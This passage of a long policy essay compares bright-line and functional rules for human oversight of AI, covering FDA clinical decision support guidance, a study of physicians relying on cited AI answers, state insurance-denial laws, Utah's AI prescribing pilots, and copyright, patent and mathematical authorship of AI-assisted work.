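The first criterion is close to a bright line, because it depends on the program's inputs. Software that reads X-rays, including mammography software like that in a large Swedish trial, is a device however carefully a radiologist checks it. The line is a little unclear in some cases. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information and the stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern, but acknowledges a continuum between them. The third criterion also contains a clear line, since software that advises patients or their carers remains a device.

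The fourth criterion is a functional test of the software and its labelling, not of the doctor. The FDA recommends that makers meet it by naming the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and explaining in plain language how the method works, what data it is based on and how well it did in validation studies. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data for each patient. In some cases the maker may need to run usability tests. The program does not become a device if a doctor never opens the explanation, because the criterion concerns what she could do with the explanation. California's credit rule is stricter on this point, since a lender falls outside it only if the reviewer actually analyses the file.

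The maker of a program that meets all four criteria can sell it without the FDA testing its accuracy. Congress made one exception, and the health secretary can return a program to regulation by formal order, after notice and comment, if the secretary finds that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### The lines the FDA drew in 2022

"Supporting" a decision and "relying primarily" on advice are vague phrases for a company deciding what to build. The FDA's 2022 guidance gave companies something easier to check. It is not binding, but a maker that departs from it risks a dispute with the agency. *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (Fulmer and Paulsen, 2022), a webinar for industry, listed which outputs met the third criterion. A list of treatment options met it, even a ranked one. A single specific diagnosis, treatment or follow-up instruction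 did not, and neither did an alarm that called for urgent action. The guidance also treated a risk score for a particular disease as a specific output, so a program that reported a patient's chance of a heart attack failed.

The agency drew both lines because of automation bias. It argued that a clinician who sees one answer is more likely to accept it without looking further, and that a clinician in a hurry has no time to look further. The lines were proxies for how much a doctor would defer to the software, which nobody could observe in advance. Anyone could count the options on the screen and ask how soon the doctor had to act.

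Proxies of this kind cover both too much and too little. Suppose a patient is allergic to every suitable antibiotic except one. A program that named the remaining drug crossed the 2022 line, but its maker could avoid this by adding two drugs that no doctor should choose. A ranked list did not cross the line, even if every doctor in the hospital always picked the top entry. Kaplow would call the line over-inclusive in the first case and under-inclusive in the second.

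### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced the 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January. Makary, then commissioner, presented the change as a cut in unnecessary regulation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) points out that the agency had not asked for public comment first.

The larger change concerns single recommendations. In March, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that a program which gives one specific output still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the program meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. Under this policy, which lawyers call enforcement discretion, the program is still legally a device, and the FDA could change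 the policy without Congress. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* describes such programs as possible "non-device" software, which makes the exemption sound firmer than it is.

The FDA did not define "clinically appropriate", as Arnold & Porter also notes. Under the 2022 test, an inspector could simply count the options on the screen. The new test depends on how many options a competent doctor would consider. The maker judges this first, and saves the cost of an FDA submission if it concludes that there is only one. The FDA's examples help somewhat. In one, software may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

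The second change has less effect than it appears to, because the FDA dropped the ban on time-critical uses from the third criterion but still considers urgency under the fourth, on the ground that a clinician without time cannot review the software's advice. In the webinar's examples, the lenient policy covers a program that predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The policy also covers software that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into a care pathway, but software that does this for back pain after an accident remains under full oversight.

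The table applies both versions of the guidance to an imaginary program for pneumonia, assuming the program explains its reasoning well enough to meet the fourth criterion wherever time allows.

| What the program does | Under the 2022 guidance | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lists several antibiotics, with the guideline's conditions for each | Not a device | Not a device |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Device | Device in law, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is appropriate |
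| Does the same and also reads the chest X-ray | Device | Device |
| Sounds an alarm when the record suggests sepsis | Device | Device |
| Recommends an antibiotic directly to the patient | Device | Device |

Only the second row changes, but it is commercially important because many clinicians want a program that gives one answer, and chatbots naturally give one.

The FDA's new guidance moves the discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion, as Cooley recognises. Arnold & Porter wrongly reports that the guidance removes it. Cooley criticises the agency for still supporting its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper, published by an aerospace institute. The criticism is fair, but the concern has better support now than it had in 2004.

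### What happened when doctors checked the sources

The fourth criterion assumes that a clinician who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks, answers a clinical question and shows the passages it relied on. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions.

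For each question, the physician first answered alone. She then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages and rated whether each passage supported the answer. Finally, she kept or changed her own answer. Nobody told her that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

Average accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent to 82.6 per cent. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. With CORA's help, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

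The decisions that matter most for the fourth criterion are those in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and there were only 48. In 25 of them, physicians judged that none of the passages supported CORA's answer, and they kept their own answer in 23 (92 per cent). In the remaining 23 decisions, they judged that at least one passage supported CORA's answer, and they kept their own in just 8 (34.8 per cent). Apparent support helped physicians when CORA was right. Those who had started with a wrong answer adopted CORA's in 93 of 121 cases with apparent support and in 17 of 50 without it.

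The two cells contain 25 and 23 decisions, so a single decision moves either percentage by about four points. Chanda and colleagues give 95 per cent intervals of 17 to 53 per cent for the lower figure and 79 to 100 per cent for the higher one. These intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 57 points.

The cause of the gap is harder to establish, because the researchers did not randomly assign which wrong answers would seem well supported. The physicians judged the support themselves, after seeing CORA's answer. Perhaps persuasive passages led them to abandon right answers. But some questions are harder and have a plausible wrong option, and that difficulty may make a physician unsure of her first answer, inclined to see support in the passage, and ready to switch. Either explanation is consistent with the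 8 out of 23. Telling them apart would require testing the same wrong answer with passages that seem to support it, passages that merely share its topic, passages that contradict it, and no passage. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the rise in accuracy may come from thinking twice.

The set-up differed from the fourth criterion in ways that could have opposite effects on how well physicians checked the advice. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, which the FDA would want a maker to show, and a doctor who recognises a source may judge it better. But they also highlighted the relevant sentences and required a verdict on every passage before the physician could continue. Few clinics require that, so checking in practice is probably less thorough.

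Even so, the pattern helps show what review can catch. Physicians were very good at rejecting wrong advice when its basis looked weak, but they usually accepted it when the basis looked strong. A cited passage can concern the right disease and the right drug and still not establish the answer. The fourth criterion does not protect against this kind of error, since the maker has shown its sources as the FDA recommends.

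The effect on physicians also depends heavily on the software's accuracy. Physicians switched 64 per cent of the time when CORA was right and they were wrong, and 35 per cent of the time when CORA was wrong and they were right. If those rates held for a less accurate program, physicians would start losing accuracy once the second situation became about 1.8 times as common as the first. In the study, the second situation arose in 48 cases and the first in 171. The exemption, however, does not depend on a program's accuracy, and the FDA does not check the accuracy of exempt programs before sale.

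Doctors' organisations have objected to carrying this burden. Vaidya (October 2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups were lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Their argument concerned regulated devices, but it has more force for exempt software, where the clinician's review is the main safeguard left.

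### Laws that let only a clinician refuse care

American health insurers often require approval before a patient has a scan or an operation, and they refuse to pay if they don't consider the treatment "medically necessary". Software now reads many of these requests. Several states have responded by allowing only a clinician to refuse a request on those grounds. The legal test is either who made the decision or what it was based on, rather than whether the clinician could check the software's reasoning. These two tests lead to different rules.

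Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide what is necessary. The law adds a functional test, because this professional must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Maryland's 2025 law also bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care.

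Texas went further in 2025 by barring companies that review requests for insurers from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". Under Nebraska's weaker wording, an AI algorithm may not be the "sole basis" for a refusal. Arizona's law, which took effect in mid-2026, requires the insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. An early version of the bill named AI, but the final text applies equally to recommendations from a nurse or a machine. Washington and several other states passed laws on the subject in 2026, and Washington's also reserves refusals for licensed clinicians.

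A rule about who makes a decision can miss cases that a rule about its basis would catch, and vice versa. Suppose an insurer's software recommends refusing a knee scan, and a physician employed by the insurer reads its one-paragraph summary for twenty seconds and clicks "agree". A rule that a physician must make the decision would allow this refusal, even though every reason for it came from the software. Now suppose the program refuses the scan with no physician involved, because its own prediction and a missing X-ray report both point that way. A rule against using an algorithm as the sole basis, read on its own, would allow that refusal, even though no human decided. A careful drafter therefore needs both kinds of rule, which California and Arizona have in different forms.

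| State | Core of the rule | Does the twenty-second refusal comply? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Software may not deny; a clinician decides after considering the patient's history and circumstances | It satisfies the first half, but probably not the second |
| Texas | No automated system may make a refusal, even partly | Doubtful: it depends on whether a recommendation is part of "making" the refusal |
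| Nebraska | AI may not be the sole basis | Probably not, unless she considered something besides the summary |
| Arizona | The medical director reviews individually and may not rely solely on another source | Probably not, for the same reason |

A "sole basis" rule has the same weakness as a literal reading of "solely" in the GDPR, since a physician who glances at the patient's age as well as the summary can argue that the algorithm was not the only basis. The Texas wording closes this gap, but if software that highlights a missing test result has "partly" made the refusal that follows, insurers have to keep nearly all software away from requests that might be refused. The law allows administrative support and fraud detection, so an insurer would presumably try to describe the highlighting as administrative.

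The word "delay" in California's law is also hard to interpret. Many insurers use software to approve simple requests at once and send the rest to a person, which takes longer. If that counts as a delay by the software, the law forbids the arrangement that best serves its purpose, in which software can approve requests but only a person can deny them. Regulators are unlikely to read the law that way, though its text would support that reading.

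These laws reserve refusals, but not approvals, for clinicians because a wrong refusal can deprive a patient of treatment. A wrong approval costs the insurer money, and the insurer can protect itself.

### Enforcement so far

Under the state laws, California's managed-care regulator can inspect an insurer's software and fine the insurer, and the Texas insurance commissioner can audit automated systems at any time. There is little public record yet of either regulator using these powers against an insurer that let software refuse care. The laws are new, and a careless physician's refusal looks the same on paper as a careful one's, as the denials that Cigna's doctors signed in bulk showed.

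According to the health policy group KFF, people in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal insurance for older Americans, appealed only about 12 per cent of refused requests in 2023. Insurers reversed more than 80 per cent of the refusals that were appealed. People who appeal probably have stronger cases, so the share of all refusals that were mistaken is probably lower, but even a much lower share would mean many mistaken refusals.

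In the best-known court case on the subject, families of Medicare Advantage members sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it relied on an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let the claim for breach of contract go ahead. The insurer's plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions, so the families may be able to enforce that promise as part of the contract, even though their case doesn't use the state laws described above.

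The state laws also do not cover most American workers insured through an employer, because their employers pay the medical bills themselves and federal law keeps states from regulating such plans. The state laws do not govern Medicare either. Under Medicare Advantage's own rule, a physician or another professional with suitable expertise has to review any refusal of care as medically unnecessary before the plan issues it. In 2024 the Medicare agency told plans that they could use algorithms to assist with decisions but had to base each decision on the patient's individual circumstances.

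### Medicare's trial of AI review

Traditional, government-run Medicare has mostly paid for care without requiring approval in advance. In January 2026 it began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to review requests for a short list of services that Medicare considers prone to waste, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. A provider can ask for approval beforehand or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before payment.

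Under WISeR, a licensed clinician must make the final decision that a request does not meet Medicare's conditions. Three of the trial's six states have passed similar laws for private insurers. The trial differs in paying each company a share of the spending that its reviews avert. To take invented figures, if a company received a tenth of the price of a $20,000 implant, a refusal that stood would bring it $2,000, while the clinician's time to confirm that refusal might cost $50. The company also employs or hires the clinician.

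This arrangement has drawn objections in Congress. The agency has tried to offset the incentive by tying payment partly to the quality of the reviews and by letting providers resubmit refused requests without limit. These safeguards act on the company. The reserved step itself does little to counter the incentive, because it specifies the reviewer's licence but not who pays her, how many requests she handles in an hour or whether anyone notices if she disagrees. Colorado's draft credit rules go further than the medical laws by protecting the reviewer from retaliation and management pressure. The trial had run for eleven months by December 2026, too short a time to judge whether the refusals were sound.

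### Utah's prescriptions, where supervision loosens

The dangerous decision in prescribing is to approve, so approval is the step reserved for a clinician. Normally only a licensed professional may write a prescription. Utah's AI policy office can temporarily relax such rules in return for agreed safeguards, an arrangement it calls "regulatory mitigation".

The first such pilot for prescriptions began in January 2026. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for people with chronic conditions. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system issued renewals in that class by itself. The pilot covered only renewals, so a human prescriber had already judged each drug suitable for the patient.

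The second pilot removes that earlier judgment. In October 2026 Utah allowed Nolla Health to let its AI issue new prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an article in the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review, describes three stages of supervision:

| Patients | What the physician does | When |
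|---|---|---|
| The first 100 | Approves every prescription | Before the patient receives it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the AI's decisions | Afterwards |
| All later patients | Checks a weekly sample | Afterwards |

In Baum and Laux's terms, the physician is a gate for the first 100 patients. From the 101st on, she is no longer a gate and not quite a switch, because the prescription has gone out by the time she sees it. Whether she can still help that patient depends on the drug. She has time to correct a prescription for a cream that irritates the skin over several weeks, but not one for a drug that could harm someone with the first dose.

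The thresholds of 100 and 500 are bright lines that anyone with the company's records can check, and the safety they provide can be calculated. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake for one patient in 200, and the physician recognises every mistake she sees. The chance that the first 100 patients include no such mistake is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61 per cent, so the first stage would more often than not end without revealing the problem. By the 500th patient the chance of having seen no mistake falls to about 8 per cent, so the second stage would very probably reveal it. For a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in 500 is again about 61 per cent.

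After that, how often the physician sees a mistake depends on the size of the weekly sample. At a rate of one mistake in 200 prescriptions, a physician who checks 20 a week would see one about every ten weeks. She would also have to recognise it, and the CORA results suggest she would miss some mistakes that come with a convincing explanation.

These counts suit mild acne treatments better than they would suit most drugs. The state also limits its commitment in its contract with the company, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The pilot lasts twelve months from the day the service opens, and the contract grants relief only from specified rules and is not an endorsement. A patient whom the AI physically harms can still sue under any law the contract does not waive, and federal law still applies in full.

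The last provision matters because a state cannot waive the FDA's rules, and software that recommends treatment to patients does not qualify for the exemption for clinicians' software. The FDA is considering a graded approach. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices places each function on a grid. One axis runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics, repeats one of the paper's examples, in which autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

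On this grid, a human signature alone would not determine a product's position. The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so a maker could not lower its product's position by adding "talk to your doctor". The agency also recognises that some users cannot check an output. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA's paper singles out measurements, signal processing and laboratory diagnostics as functions where this can happen. But the paper only requests comments and proposes no policy, and the comment period closed on 19 October. Covington adds that the paper leaves open which programs count as devices, so for now a maker still has to start with the four criteria.

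## Authorship: which contributions must come from a person

Rules on authorship mostly concern the person seeking a copyright, a patent or a published paper, whereas rules on credit and medicine protect the person affected by a decision, such as a borrower or a patient. Arguments about AI and authorship often confuse the question of who may be named as the author or inventor with the question of how much that person must have contributed. Nearly all courts, patent offices and journals use a bright-line rule for the first question. For the second, they either use a functional test or don't address it.

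### Who may be named

In November 2018, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named the "Creativity Machine", an AI system he had built, as its author, according to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The court read the Copyright Act as "making humanity a necessary condition for authorship", according to IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 without comment, as Bomboy (2026) reported in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*.

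The judges decided little beyond that. Thaler's fallback argument was that he was the author because he had made the machine, but he had waived it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025). The court therefore left open how much a person has to do when she uses AI as a tool. A commentary on the case, Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, welcomes the ruling but expects its practical effect to be "thin". That seems right, because Thaler lost for naming a machine as the author on the form, and hardly anyone else wants to do that.

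Thaler had also filed patent applications that listed an AI system as the sole inventor. In 2022 another appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* that only natural persons can be inventors (Mayer Brown, 2026). *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the current notice from the US Patent and Trademark Office, directs examiners to reject any application that lists an AI system as an inventor. If an applicant first filed abroad and named only an AI tool, the applicant cannot claim the earlier filing date. If the foreign application named a person and an AI as joint inventors, the applicant can proceed by leaving the AI off the American form. The outcome therefore depends on whether the foreign application names a person, even when the AI contributed equally to the invention in both cases.

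Journals drew the same line in 2023. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) recognises people as authors only if they contributed substantially to the research, drafted or critically revised the text, approved the final version and agreed to answer for the work. It added that chatbots cannot be authors because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors, also ruled out AI authorship because a tool cannot take responsibility for a paper, declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright licence. Both bodies expect researchers to disclose how they used AI.

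Journals keep chatbots off the byline for reasons that don't depend on how much of the work the chatbot did. They exclude one that wrote every sentence on the same ground as one that only fixed the commas. A researcher who had a chatbot write every sentence can still meet the ICMJE's drafting condition by revising the text critically.

### How the Copyright Office divides a mixed work

How much a person must have done is harder to say, and the US Copyright Office has worked out the most detailed answer. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the Office concedes that "few bright-line rules are possible". It considers who determined the expression in each part of a work, rather than labeling the whole work human or machine-made. Expression means the particular words, lines or sounds, which copyright protects, but never the idea behind them.

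Some uses of AI do not weaken copyright. A film studio can use it to make an actor look younger or to remove a crowd from a scene. A novelist can ask a chatbot for an outline and still hold the copyright in a book she writes herself, because none of the chatbot's output ends up in the text.

The US Copyright Office is strictest about prompts. It treats a prompt as an instruction that conveys an idea, and it relies on older cases about commissions. In one, an appeals court held that a charity did not become a joint author of a sculpture by giving the artist detailed suggestions. To illustrate the point, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday paper and smoking a pipe, with fog, specific lighting and "highly detailed wood". The picture had the glasses and the pipe but not the wood, and the cat held its newspaper in a human hand.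 The same prompt later produced a very different cat. The Office concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors, however long they spend on the prompts, since copyright does not reward effort.

Copyright is more likely to protect a person's own material if it remains visible in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses growing from it and used software to render the drawing realistically. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the resulting image, *Rose Enigma*, but the registration covered only the human drawing still visible in it, not the realistic lips and lighting.

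Editing and arranging can also count as authorship. In the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the U.S. Copyright Office protected the text a person wrote and her selection and placement of the pictures, but not the pictures themselves, which the image generator Midjourney made. Arranging only two or three items is generally not enough. The Office decides case by case whether a person's changes to a machine's output are original enough.

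An applicant whose work contains more than a de minimis amount of AI material must disclose it and briefly describe what she contributed. The registration then covers her part. The Copyright Office requires a similar disclaimer when a work includes someone else's writing or material already in the public domain.

### An illustrated book, part by part

Suppose a writer publishes a picture book about a lighthouse keeper, with a story, an afterword and sixteen pictures. The table applies the Office's approach to each part.

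| Part | How she made it | What her copyright covers | What she tells the Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | A chatbot suggested ten plots; she chose one and wrote the text | All of the text | Nothing about AI |
| Afterword | A chatbot drafted it; she changed almost every line | Her selection and arrangement, and perhaps her rewriting | AI wrote the draft |
| Eleven pictures | She wrote prompts and picked the results she liked | Nothing in any single picture | AI made the pictures |
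| Three pictures | Software made them; she repainted most of the figures | Her repainting, if it is original enough | AI made the underlying pictures |
| One photograph | She took it; software removed a tourist | All of it | Nothing about AI |
| Cover picture | She drew it; software added colour and depth | The drawing, as far as it shows in the result | AI added the colour and depth |
| Layout | She placed text and pictures on each page | The selection and arrangement | She claims it as her own |

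The afterword is the least certain part. The Fashion Law's list includes the writer Shupe, whose lawyer said she had adjusted "almost every line" of a ChatGPT text. The Copyright Office registered her selection and arrangement of the text but not the sentences themselves. Its 2025 report leaves more room for creative changes and might support a stronger claim today.

In the United States, a rival could print the eleven pictures on mugs without permission, but could not reprint the story or copy the book page by page.

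None of this shows on the title page, which names only the writer. If she made a second book in an afternoon by asking a chatbot for a story and sixteen pictures and changing nothing, its title page could name her too, although she could register almost nothing in the book for copyright. The title page of a third book, written and painted without any software, would look the same. She follows the naming rule in all three cases by not naming software on the title page, which she wouldn't have done anyway.

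The copyright registration is a little more informative because it records that the first book contains AI pictures. But the government asks for a "brief" and "high-level" disclaimer, so "AI-generated images excluded" could refer to one picture or eleven. The disclaimer also depends on the applicant's honesty, and later sections discuss how often people don't disclose AI use.

### More than 600 prompts

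Jason Allen won a prize for digital art at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. That September he applied to register the picture with the Copyright Office without mentioning AI. The Office already knew he had used AI because of the prize, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. Allen then explained that he had entered prompts and revisions into Midjourney at least 624 times, though he declined to disclose them, as the law firm Reed Smith notes. He had then edited the image in Photoshop. The Office offered to register his own changes if he disclaimed the Midjourney image. He refused and sued in 2024.

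Allen argues that the U.S. Copyright Office holds him to a standard it has never applied to photographers, who own their pictures even when chance plays a part. In the Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government answers that he supplied ideas and chose among results, which is not authorship however hard he worked. It adds that he could probably have registered the picture with a disclaimer, as thousands of others have done with works made using AI.

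Whether Allen's 624 rounds of prompting support his claim to authorship depends on how the rounds were connected. If the software offers four pictures each time and every round starts afresh, he has picked one picture out of 2,496. The Office takes this view when it compares repeated prompting to rolling dice again. But if each round starts from the picture he chose in the previous one, his choices build on each other, and after ten rounds he has made one of more than a million possible sequences of choices. The Office accepts that tools for regenerating a selected region of a picture may give the user enough control. Those tools also work by prompts, so its line between prompting and editing is less clear than it first appears.

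Ankit Sahni filed a related case in California in May 2026. He gave an AI program his own photograph of a sunset and had it apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused registration because, unlike the drawing in *Rose Enigma*, the photograph was not clearly visible in the result. According to *Copyrighting AI and Art* (IP & Media Law Updates, 2026), critics say the Office promises to examine each case but in practice refuses whenever AI shaped the expression. If Sahni wins on that ground, he might gain only a more careful examination of his application.

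Kaplow's analysis offers a simple explanation for the critics' complaint. The Office examines about half a million applications a year. If a tenth of them involved AI and each of those took an extra hour, the work would occupy about 25 full-time examiners. An agency with that workload will tend to turn a functional test into something its staff can apply quickly, such as "prompts alone are not enough." The Office says it may revise that conclusion if users gain more control over what the software produces.

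Allen's case may produce the first American ruling on how much human direction is enough. Both sides had submitted their arguments by early 2026. The case was still pending in July, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared, and the court had apparently not ruled by early December.

### Prompting as authorship in China

The Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite result on similar facts in November 2023. The claimant, Li, made an image with the generator Stable Diffusion. Like the American courts, the Chinese court accepted that an author must be human. But it held that Li was the author, because Li had selected more than 150 prompts and made further adjustments, according to the Copyright Office's survey of other countries. South Korea's official guide is closer to the American position. Under it, copyright protects only the parts that a person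 added or changed.

Chinese courts have since rejected some prompters' claims to authorship. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused protection for Midjourney pictures of a chair after the claimant could neither reproduce them nor document how they were made. The Beijing Internet Court also turned down a claimant who offered only an after-the-fact reconstruction of the process. The Chinese test therefore depends heavily on proof, the last of the four parts of a rule. Allen, who used more than four times as many prompts as Li, might have a better claim to authorship in Beijing than in Colorado, but he would probably have to produce the prompts he has so far kept confidential.

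### Two tests for inventors

The US Patent Office had to decide how much a person must contribute to an invention that AI helped to make, and it has given two answers. The first came in February 2024. The Office borrowed a test that courts use when several people claim to have invented something together, known as the *Pannu* factors after a 1998 case. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), an inventor had to:

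1. contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work;
2. make a contribution that is "not insignificant in quality" when measured against the full invention;
3. do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art.

The 2024 guidance applied this to people working with AI. Merely recognising that an AI system's output was a useful invention did not necessarily make someone an inventor, but designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution to a specific problem might.

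On 26 November 2025 the Office withdrew this guidance entirely. Its legal reason was that the *Pannu* factors test whether several people are joint inventors. An AI system is not a person, so someone who works alone with AI has no co-inventor to be compared with. The withdrawal also had a political reason. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal's Approach* (2025) reports that it carries out a January 2025 order by President Trump telling agencies to revise the previous administration's AI policies.

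The replacement returns to the ordinary test of conception, which is whether the inventor formed in her own mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research. AI counts as a tool, like laboratory equipment.

Suppose a chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and it returns a complete structure that works when she makes it. Under the 2024 test, an examiner would have measured her prompt and laboratory work against the whole invention, and might have found them too slight. Under the 2025 notice, inventorship depends on what she had in mind. She had only a goal, which is not enough, until she read the complete idea in the model's answer. If a colleague had given her the structure, the colleague would be the inventor. The notice says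 that AI systems may "generate ideas" and remain tools, but it does not settle whether a person who receives a complete idea has conceived it.

A patent examiner is unlikely to question who the inventor was, because the Office presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. The functional test still exists, but in most applications the Office applies only a bright-line rule on inventorship, that a person must be named on the form. A competitor may raise the question years later in a lawsuit, since courts can invalidate a patent that names the wrong inventor.

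### Mathematicians and the byline

Mathematicians have been arguing about authorship all year, because AI now produces whole proofs. Etingof and Gerovitch, both at MIT, write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that language models can produce a decent result, and sometimes an excellent one, within an hour and with little or no human help. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* that about half of new mathematics papers disclose AI contributions.

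The strictest position comes from Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026), in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed and more than 2,600 people have signed. It reserves credit and responsibility for humans, who must disclose their tools and answer for the correctness of their proofs. AI companies have not followed a single practice. According to Quanta, OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. Anthropic's mathematician Levent Alpöge used a third form in November 2026, when he announced on his personal website that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude", in the words of Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*

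These bylines show how little a naming rule reveals. OpenAI's signature credits no automated system, so it follows that half of the Leiden Declaration, but readers cannot tell from it which people will answer for the proof or how much of it a machine wrote. Anthropic's byline openly breaks the rule, and readers learn more from it. A mathematician who publishes a chatbot's proof under her own name fully complies with the rule, and readers will know where the proof came from only if she discloses it.

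Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, proposed a different line in May, after an internal OpenAI model answered an open question. While only OpenAI could use the model, the post accepted the company as an author. Once the company released the model, an outsider who solved a problem with it, even with a single prompt, would be the author and would only have to disclose the model's role. This is a workable bright line because anyone can check whether a model is public. But the rule depends on who has access to the model, which might do the same work the day before its release and the day after.

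Some mathematicians refused to sign the Leiden Declaration because they think an AI system that finds a valid proof can deserve authorship. Michael Harris, one of the declaration's authors, replied in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* that keeping authorship human is a political position and does not follow from any abstract concept of an author. He finds precedents in physics. Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational really* describes how the team behind a detector at Stanford decided in 1988, years before the detector had taken any measurements, that every physicist in the collaboration would be an author of its physics papers, with engineers included only on the first. Harris's openness about the politics helps his case, because on Schelling's argument a community can choose a conspicuous line without claiming that the line measures anyone's contribution.

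Others want to measure contributions directly. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes subtracting from a paper everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, "even if a human happened to perform that component manually". People would get credit for what remains, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating a concept. Guo also wants authors to disclose what they used AI for, such as literature search, proof repair or drafting. That would make the figure of one half much more informative, since it now includes both papers that used AI to check the bibliography and papers that used it to produce the proof.

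Subtracting what AI could have done is harder to defend. It is much harsher than copyright law, which still protects a drawing that Midjourney could have matched. The result also depends on when the test is applied. A lemma that took someone a month in 2024 may take a model a minute in 2026, and a model since trained on the paper may reproduce the rest as well. An evaluator would have to fix a date and a set of tools, and run those tools without the paper in their training data.

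Etingof and Gerovitch propose that universities hire and train mathematicians on the basis of talks, discussion and oral examination, and give less weight to publication records and to who proved something first. Under this arrangement, a candidate who got her theorem from a model but can defend it for an hour at a blackboard would do better than one who cannot explain a paper that carries only her name. The committee would judge what each candidate understands, which it can observe, and would no longer need to know how much of the paper she wrote.

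## Weapons: how much human judgment an attack requires

An officer may have only seconds to decide whether to approve an attack, and nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong house. Rules on weapons therefore depend heavily on what people decide before an attack begins. States have no common legislature, so they negotiate these rules. They have agreed only on functional wording for conventional weapons, while the United States and China have agreed on a fixed line for nuclear weapons.

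### The steps of an attack

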